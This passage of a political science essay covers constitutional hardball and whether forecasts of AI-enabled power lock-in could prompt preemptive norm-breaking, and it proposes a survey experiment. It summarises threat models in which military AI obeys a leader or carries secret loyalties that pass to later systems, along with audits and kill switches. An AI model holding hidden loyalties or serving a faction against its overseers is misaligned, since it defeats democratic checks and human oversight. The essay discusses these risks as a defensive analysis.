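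Fishkin and Pozen accept the core of this but doubt that anyone can draw a bright line. They compare two cases. In one, a Senate majority drops the "blue slip" custom, which let senators block some judicial nominees from their own states. In the other, officials purge the voter rolls by crudely matching names and birthdays, knowing that this will mostly remove the other party's voters. Both are hardball, but the purge is far harder, perhaps impossible, to justify. Hardball that gives the vote to people who ought to have it may be especially easy to defend.

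By this standard, statehood for Washington, D.C., is easier to defend than adding justices, even though both would help Democrats. California's 2025 map is harder to judge because it was a temporary gerrymander that voters approved in response to another gerrymander. Shugerman notes that many people in baseball accept throwing at a batter in revenge, although the umpire still ejects the pitcher. Federal courts do not police partisan gerrymandering in this way.

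### Neutral rules and the problem of consent

Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, describes anti-hardball as the set of rules that both parties would choose if they did not know which of them would be in power. His leading example is independent redistricting commissions. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that voters can create them for congressional districts by ballot initiative, but only 18 states let voters amend their constitutions without involving the legislature or the governor. Elsewhere, the politicians who draw the maps usually have to agree to give up that power.

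A redistricting commission in one state can also turn into one-sided restraint. California's commission constrained Democrats while the Texas legislature was free to redraw its districts, and Democrats set the commission aside for that reason. A national rule would avoid this problem. In 2021 House Democrats passed a bill requiring commissions in every state, but Senate Republicans filibustered it. Pozen had foreseen in 2019 that such a voting bill might not pass unless Democrats first abolished the filibuster.

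The party in power has little reason to give up an advantage, so Pozen concludes that some neutral rules may not be achievable without hardball, or at least a credible threat of it. The threat to flood the House of Lords worked this way. But a party loses some of its leverage if it admits it is threatening only to bargain, and if it keeps quiet about its aims, it looks like any other party grabbing power.

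### A party that fears court expansion

Republicans, who have a six-to-three majority on the Supreme Court, could say they sincerely fear that Democrats will add four justices after winning Congress and the presidency. Some Democrats have now settled on a Court of 13 seats.

None of the three kinds of advice supports the obvious preemptive move, which is to add justices first. If the party added two, its six-to-three majority would become eight to three, and the rival would need six new seats for a majority instead of four. A single law can create six seats as easily as four. The party would gain almost nothing and lose its best argument against expansion, the long-standing norm of nine justices.

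Scholars who favor restraint advise the party to leave the Court alone, keep the filibuster and rely on voters and doubters within the rival party to prevent court-packing. This advice has some historical support. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked for up to six more justices when Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, and the Senate voted 70 to 20 to shelve the plan. It helped that the Court had begun to uphold his laws and that a conservative justice was retiring. If the rival packed the Court anyway, the party would lose its majority there and gain nothing from its restraint.

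Under the retaliation approach, the party waits until its rival actually expands the court but warns beforehand that it will respond in proportion. If the rival added four justices, the party's appointees would be outnumbered seven to six, and adding two of its own would give the party an eight-to-seven majority. The rival could then add another two. In a working paper that treats court-packing as both a remedy and a disease, the constitutional scholar Tom Daly (2022) calls this a "packing spiral." The warning can deter only if the rival expects the party to return to power. A party that believes its next defeat will be permanent does not expect to carry out the threat, which undermines the deterrent.

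The rival would also call its expansion of the Court retaliation for the Senate's treatment of Merrick Garland. Daly has suggested that court-packing is justified only if no similarly effective alternative exists. *“Good” Court-Packing in the Real World*, a 2022 post on the blog of the International Association of Constitutional Law, calls this sensible in theory but questions it in practice. In *The Unfortunate Necessity of Court Packing to Stop America’s Authoritarian Drift*, Craig proposes temporary packing tied to reforms made by constitutional amendment, so that neither side could pack the Court again. But if the amendment failed, the packing might remain without the reforms.

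Under Shugerman's distinction, even a well-founded fear that the other party will add justices would not justify voter purges or restrictive voting laws, because adding justices does not stop anyone from voting.

Under neutral rules, the party would offer a trade while it still has something to give. In Pozen's plan, justices would serve 18 years and a president would appoint one every two years, so a party that won three presidential elections in a row would name six of the nine. Pozen thinks an ordinary law might be enough and would be hard to undo. The fearful party would probably want an amendment that also fixed the number of seats, because it fears the other side will add seats by ordinary law. In return, it would give up the prospect of controlling the Court for decades. The amendment that House Republicans brought to a vote in September fixed the number at nine but offered Democrats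 no comparable concession.

A party that refuses this trade may still be sincere in its fear. It may think expansion is unlikely and its majority too valuable to give up. But then its fear is too weak to justify breaking norms elsewhere. An amendment needs support from both parties, and they are more likely to agree on one before November 2028, while neither knows which of them would gain by refusing.

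## Forecasts of AI-enabled lock-in: could they start the same cycle?

Rulers who want to keep power after losing an election need other people's help, and some of those people refuse. In January 2021 Georgia's secretary of state refused to find the votes Donald Trump asked for, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes. Some researchers forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) could make such help unnecessary. They fear AI-enabled lock-in, in which control of advanced AI lets a person, party or state hold power indefinitely. A party that believed its rival could achieve this would have a stronger reason to strike first than the Federalists had in 1801 or Civic Platform had in 2015.

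### How control of AI could make power permanent

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the fact that large projects need many people, each of whom can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and a coup needs soldiers. If AI systems did the work instead, a small group could act without persuading anyone.

80,000 Hours describes three ways such a group might seize a government. Engineers could train military AI systems to obey a head of state rather than the law. Insiders could build in a secret loyalty to themselves, which the systems might pass on to later generations of AI. An attacker could also hack many military systems at once. Changes in government revenue might pose a slower threat. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and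 content, because it would no longer depend on their work and taxes.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the ways leaders have lost power and suggest how AI could close off these routes.

| How leaders have lost power | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| Generals, ministers or directors turn against them | Loyal AI systems carry out the leader's orders directly |
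| Workers, soldiers or officials withhold their cooperation | Automated workplaces, armies and police no longer need them |
| A rival country or company overtakes them | A lead in AI that feeds on itself keeps rivals behind |
| The leader dies, or society's values change | AI systems go on applying the old values |

Lock-in may not require a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she did not expect the United States to take away the vote. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, and voters elect whoever promises the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

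The proponents also have doubts. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and reports that experts disagree about which mechanism matters most. It accepts that AI might not become powerful enough, that feedback from automated AI research might be too weak to give one developer a lasting lead, and that ordinary regulation might be enough. People plotting to seize power might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its late-2025 level.

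Most feared majorities ended within a few years, but we can't tell from that record whether the AI forecast is right, because the forecast is that the conditions behind the record would disappear. Michael Anton also thought in 2016 that the old pattern no longer applied, and he was wrong. Outsiders can check part of the AI forecast in advance, which they couldn't do with his. They can look at whether people still command the troops, count the votes and collect the taxes, because those people can refuse. Hadshar's gradual version is harder to check, because the early stages might look like normal corruption.

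### What the forecast changes in the game

In the assurance game, a party needs more trust in its rival the more it would lose from the rival's first strike, and lock-in is about the largest loss a party could imagine. If a party believes that a rival's strike has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing lock-in, with a loss of 1,000, and would otherwise do no extra harm, the average extra loss is 10. The party then does better to hold back only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that the rival will too, compared with 50 per cent without the forecast. A forecast that most politicians find far-fetched could therefore still affect what they do. But anyone could use the same arithmetic to justify a strike by naming a large enough catastrophe, which is a reason to distrust the argument.

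In the repeated game, lock-in would end the rival's chance to return to power and retaliate. Belief in lock-in therefore tempts a party to play hardball as much when it expects to control AI itself as when it fears its rival will.

The forecast also implies a deadline, because a party can safely wait only if it could still retaliate after its rival struck. Suppose a party with the payoffs from the assurance game is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back. If it could answer a strike in time, it would end up with 1 when the rival struck, the same as if both had struck. Restraint would then be worth 2.6 and striking first 1.8. If the rival's strike settled everything before the party could answer, the party would get −10, the average loss, and restraint would be worth only 0.4. Hadshar has this kind of worry about checks and balances, which developed over centuries to work at human speed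 and may not keep up with AI.

The best objection to abolishing the filibuster first is that the next majority could repeal whatever Republicans passed. That objection would not restrain a party that believed the first to control advanced AI would keep it. For now, though, American parties control orders, contracts and laws, not AI systems, and the next government can reverse all three. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI.

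### Could it lead to preemptive hardball?

Some moves of this kind could be lawful, or arguably lawful. A president facing defeat might use emergency powers to put an AI developer under the control of loyal officials. A party that had just lost an election might use its last weeks in control of Congress to strip the incoming president of authority over military AI. An administration might steer contracts towards companies whose leaders support it. There are few settled norms about AI, so these moves would break older ones, such as the expectation that governments do not choose software suppliers for their politics.

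80,000 Hours illustrates its forecast with a fictional scenario that begins with such a move. The US government, afraid that China will soon overtake it, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. Within a few years, the company's executives steer every major decision. The government fears a foreign rival rather than an opposing party, but its attempt to prevent one concentration of power produces another.

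Each party could also find someone to fear in the forecasts. Hadshar mentions a head of state who uses personally loyal military AI to cancel elections, and Democrats such as Gavin Newsom already feared a cancelled election in 2028. Republicans could point to AI companies whose staff they regard as liberal.

Few politicians seem to hold this belief, however. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on because new models had arrived so fast. Even well-informed politicians have been cautious. Axios surveyed Democrats who might run for president for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), and about half, including Newsom and Kamala Harris, did not respond. Only Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed support for a pause in building data centres.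 According to GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*, Vance has dismissed technology companies' talk of existential risk as a lobbying tactic. Silence about data centres is only indirect evidence of politicians' views on lock-in, and some may fear it privately, but they can do little to persuade voters of a fear they don't express.

Many of the warnings also describe a danger to both parties. In Hadshar's scenario, oligarchs win whichever party holds office. NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* reports that Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has said he fears that "our democracy and many others could frankly collapse" under the effects of AI, which would be a failure of the system rather than a Republican victory.

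Public concern crosses party lines too. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that large majorities of both parties' voters want politicians to oppose the AI industry. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, on Schneier on Security, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how the backlash has produced strange alliances. In November, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

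Agreement of this kind can break down quickly. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Trump and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, briefly sounded alike on data centres. Then Hochul ordered a moratorium, and a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to weaken America's edge over China. People who agree that AI needs more regulation may still distrust each other over who should control it, and in an assurance game that distrust can prevent cooperation.

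### Evidence from American politics, 2024–26

This section classifies each case by how strong the evidence is that fear of a rival controlling AI motivated a political act. A case counts as a stated motive if the person who acted gave that fear as the reason. It counts as an inference if words and actions fit the fear but nobody explicitly connected them. It counts as speculation if it is only a forecast, or an interpretation with no act or testimony to support it.

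The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has stated his motive most clearly. He had backed Democrats for president from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, but he endorsed Trump in July 2024. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* puts his donations to pro-Trump groups at $4.5 million or more. After the election, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden officials had said in meetings that spring that AI would be "two or three companies and we're just gonna control them". When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, he replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" (Washington Examiner, *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*). In a longer account that Mind Matters printed, he said the officials meant to carry out the plan in Biden's second term, so he was acting on a prediction about what the other side would do if it won.

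Both the prediction and the motive are open to doubt. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also met the administration about AI, and TechCrunch reports that he denied that officials had ever described such a plan. Around the time of the endorsement, Andreessen gave other reasons for it. Fortune (2024) quotes him warning that a proposed tax on unrealised gains would mean that "venture capital just ends", and he also complained that banks had closed the accounts of some 30 technology founders. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* concludes that investors like him really wanted access and power. But it also quotes his business partner, Ben Horowitz, who, while Biden was still in office, welcomed the Republican promise to repeal Biden's AI order. So AI was probably a real concern, but not the only one.

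Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, it does not describe preemptive hardball. Endorsing a candidate breaks no norm, and he feared that a few government-controlled companies would shut out the start-ups he invests in, not that one party would become impossible to vote out. His later spending is consistent with this. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), he and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Someone who thought Democratic control of AI would be permanent would be unlikely to fund Democrats, although the network backed only Republicans in the three competitive midterm general-election races it spent on.

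In her Washington Examiner column, Elizabeth Stauffer went further than Andreessen. She argued that those who control AI will have extraordinary power and asked whether anyone believed that "the Democrats would pass up the chance to dominate AI". This is the familiar claim that the other side would do it, applied to AI. It is speculation, and she proposed no specific action in response.

Vice President Vance has evidently worried that AI would spread his opponents' opinions. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he promised that American AI would be "free from ideological bias" (Fortune, 2025). Later, at a Bitcoin conference, he repeated the idea that AI is "fundamentally a left-leaning or a communist technology" and said that this was an oversimplification with some truth in it (eWeek, *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist*). Peter Thiel, an investor who helped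 start Vance's career, has made a similar claim, which Third Way, a centrist think tank close to the Democrats, quotes as "crypto is libertarian; AI is communist". Vance did not say that AI would keep his opponents in office, so the link between his worry and lock-in is a guess.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state laws on AI. According to Schneier on Security, Congress had been "essentially unanimous" in defeating an earlier moratorium on such laws, so the order is arguably hardball. But fear of a rival's permanent power does not appear to have been the issue for either side. Schneier on Security describes the order as a priority of the industry, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) called it a "con" to enrich the president and his associates.

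Fights over procurement and surveillance are closer to the forecast. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Department of War over military use of Anthropic's models a "warning shot" for the concentration of power. They are inferring where such disputes could lead, and their remark is not evidence about why either side acted. The dispute was between a company and a government department, rather than between political parties.

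The midterm campaigns also brought in groups that Gage calls AI populists, who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, aims to make AI money "politically toxic". All ten candidates that it and its ally Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, but nine were Republicans in a strongly Democratic year, so the groups' spending may have made little difference. The groups said they feared AI companies and donors, so any fear of permanent Republican rule is an inference. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) gives a simpler reason for Democrats' interest in AI, that candidates saw an opportunity.

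A forecast from Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, might frighten Democrats more. In March 2026 he said that AI would reduce the economic power of "humanities trained, largely Democratic voters" and increase that of working-class, often male voters, as Fortune reports. Karp's prediction is speculation, and people who lose income can still vote. But Palantir sells software to the government, and a party that already distrusts the company could take his prediction as a plan.

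The evidence so far therefore includes one prominent case in which fear of AI-enabled lock-in was the stated motive for an ordinary political act, and no clear case in which it led anyone to break norms. That may change as AI becomes a bigger electoral issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters in November 2026 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

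### How warnings could backfire

80,000 Hours lists several ways in which efforts to prevent extreme concentration of power could make it more likely. They could mobilise people who stand to gain from it, and publicity about how a small group might take over could give such a group ideas. They could also set off a "scramble for power", a form of the subversion dilemma in which people try to seize control first because they think everyone else is trying to. Because badly executed plans could backfire, 80,000 Hours advises most people for now to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

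Other measures could help one potential usurper by hindering another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight, which might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Hadshar thinks audits that look for secret loyalties in AI systems are useful, but that they might shift the odds between actors rather than reduce the total risk. For example, an audit could expose a system that secretly served a chief executive but do nothing about one that openly served a president. 80,000 Hours is more confident about audits and lists them among the measures that are hard to misuse.

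The "kill switches" now under discussion in Washington present the same difficulty. A power to shut down AI systems could stop a system that had escaped control, or a company trying to use one against the government. The party holding that power could also use it to disable a developer whose owners supported the other party. Each party might therefore support or oppose the law depending on who would control the switch.

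80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" in place of "power grabs". This makes sense in terms of the assurance game, because a warning that names no enemy doesn't have to lower either party's trust in the other. The drawback is that a vague warning is easy to ignore and, if there were a real plot, would not name the culprit. Capoccia described how defenders of democracy in general have the weakest evidence when action is easiest, and people who give these warnings face the same problem.

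Hadshar currently leans towards measures that would help no matter who poses the danger. She would like Congress, the courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's, and she prefers several competing developers under international oversight to a single government project. She stresses that she is uncertain about priorities. These measures resemble neutral rules more than they resemble the other remedies that scholars propose for hardball. They also need the consent of people who may lose by them, including the sitting president.

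Neither party can know who will control the government's AI systems after 2028. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, urged both parties to cooperate on bills for an AI kill switch and AI incident reporting. Trump had promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto", but Giella suggests he might reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with bipartisan support.

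### An experiment on lock-in warnings

80,000 Hours cites no test of the backfire effects it lists, and none of the experiments on fear or retaliation mentioned AI. A lock-in warning could work in either direction, as the scenes of democratic collapse did when they lowered support for undemocratic practices but raised it for violence. An experiment could test such warnings in the following way:

1. Recruit about 3,500 Democrats and Republicans and assign them at random to five groups of 700.
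2. Give one group a neutral article about AI and the economy. Give each of the others a short warning, based on published forecasts, that control of advanced AI could bring great political power.
3. Vary two things in the warnings. The people who gain control are either leaders of the reader's rival party or company executives with no party, and their power either lasts indefinitely or ends with their next defeat.
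4. Ask how likely participants think the danger is, how long it would last, and how likely the rival party is to respect the rules.
5. Ask what their own party should do first. The options would include the Braley team's seven breaches, a seizure of AI companies under emergency powers, and limits on the next president's authority that a losing party passes before it leaves office.
6. Ask about rules that would bind both parties, such as equal access to AI for Congress and the courts.
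7. Repeat the questions two weeks later, then explain the purpose of the experiment to everyone.

If fear of a permanent majority drives norm-breaking, people who read that the rival's power would last indefinitely should accept more hardball than people who read that it would end. If the warning about company executives raises support for neutral rules but not for hardball, advocates could use it to warn the public with less risk of encouraging hardball. If every warning has the same effect, readers are probably reacting to AI or to danger in general.

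Groups of 700 would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, less than half the Braley team's original effect. They would need about twice as many people in each group to test whether permanence matters more for a rival party than for executives.

A second round could borrow the Braley team's design by asking participants to guess how many of the other party's supporters would let a president from that party use military AI against opponents, then showing them the answer. If the true figure was low and learning it made participants less willing to act preemptively, advocates could publish such figures alongside their warnings. Researchers would also need to test legislators and their staff, who would make the decisions. Few would agree to take part, so the study could detect only large effects.

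Another version of the warning could include the forecasters' own doubts. Druckman found that a short caution about polls removed most of the effect of his corrections. A statement that the routes to lock-in are speculative might likewise weaken the fear, but it might also weaken support for the neutral safeguards the forecasters want.
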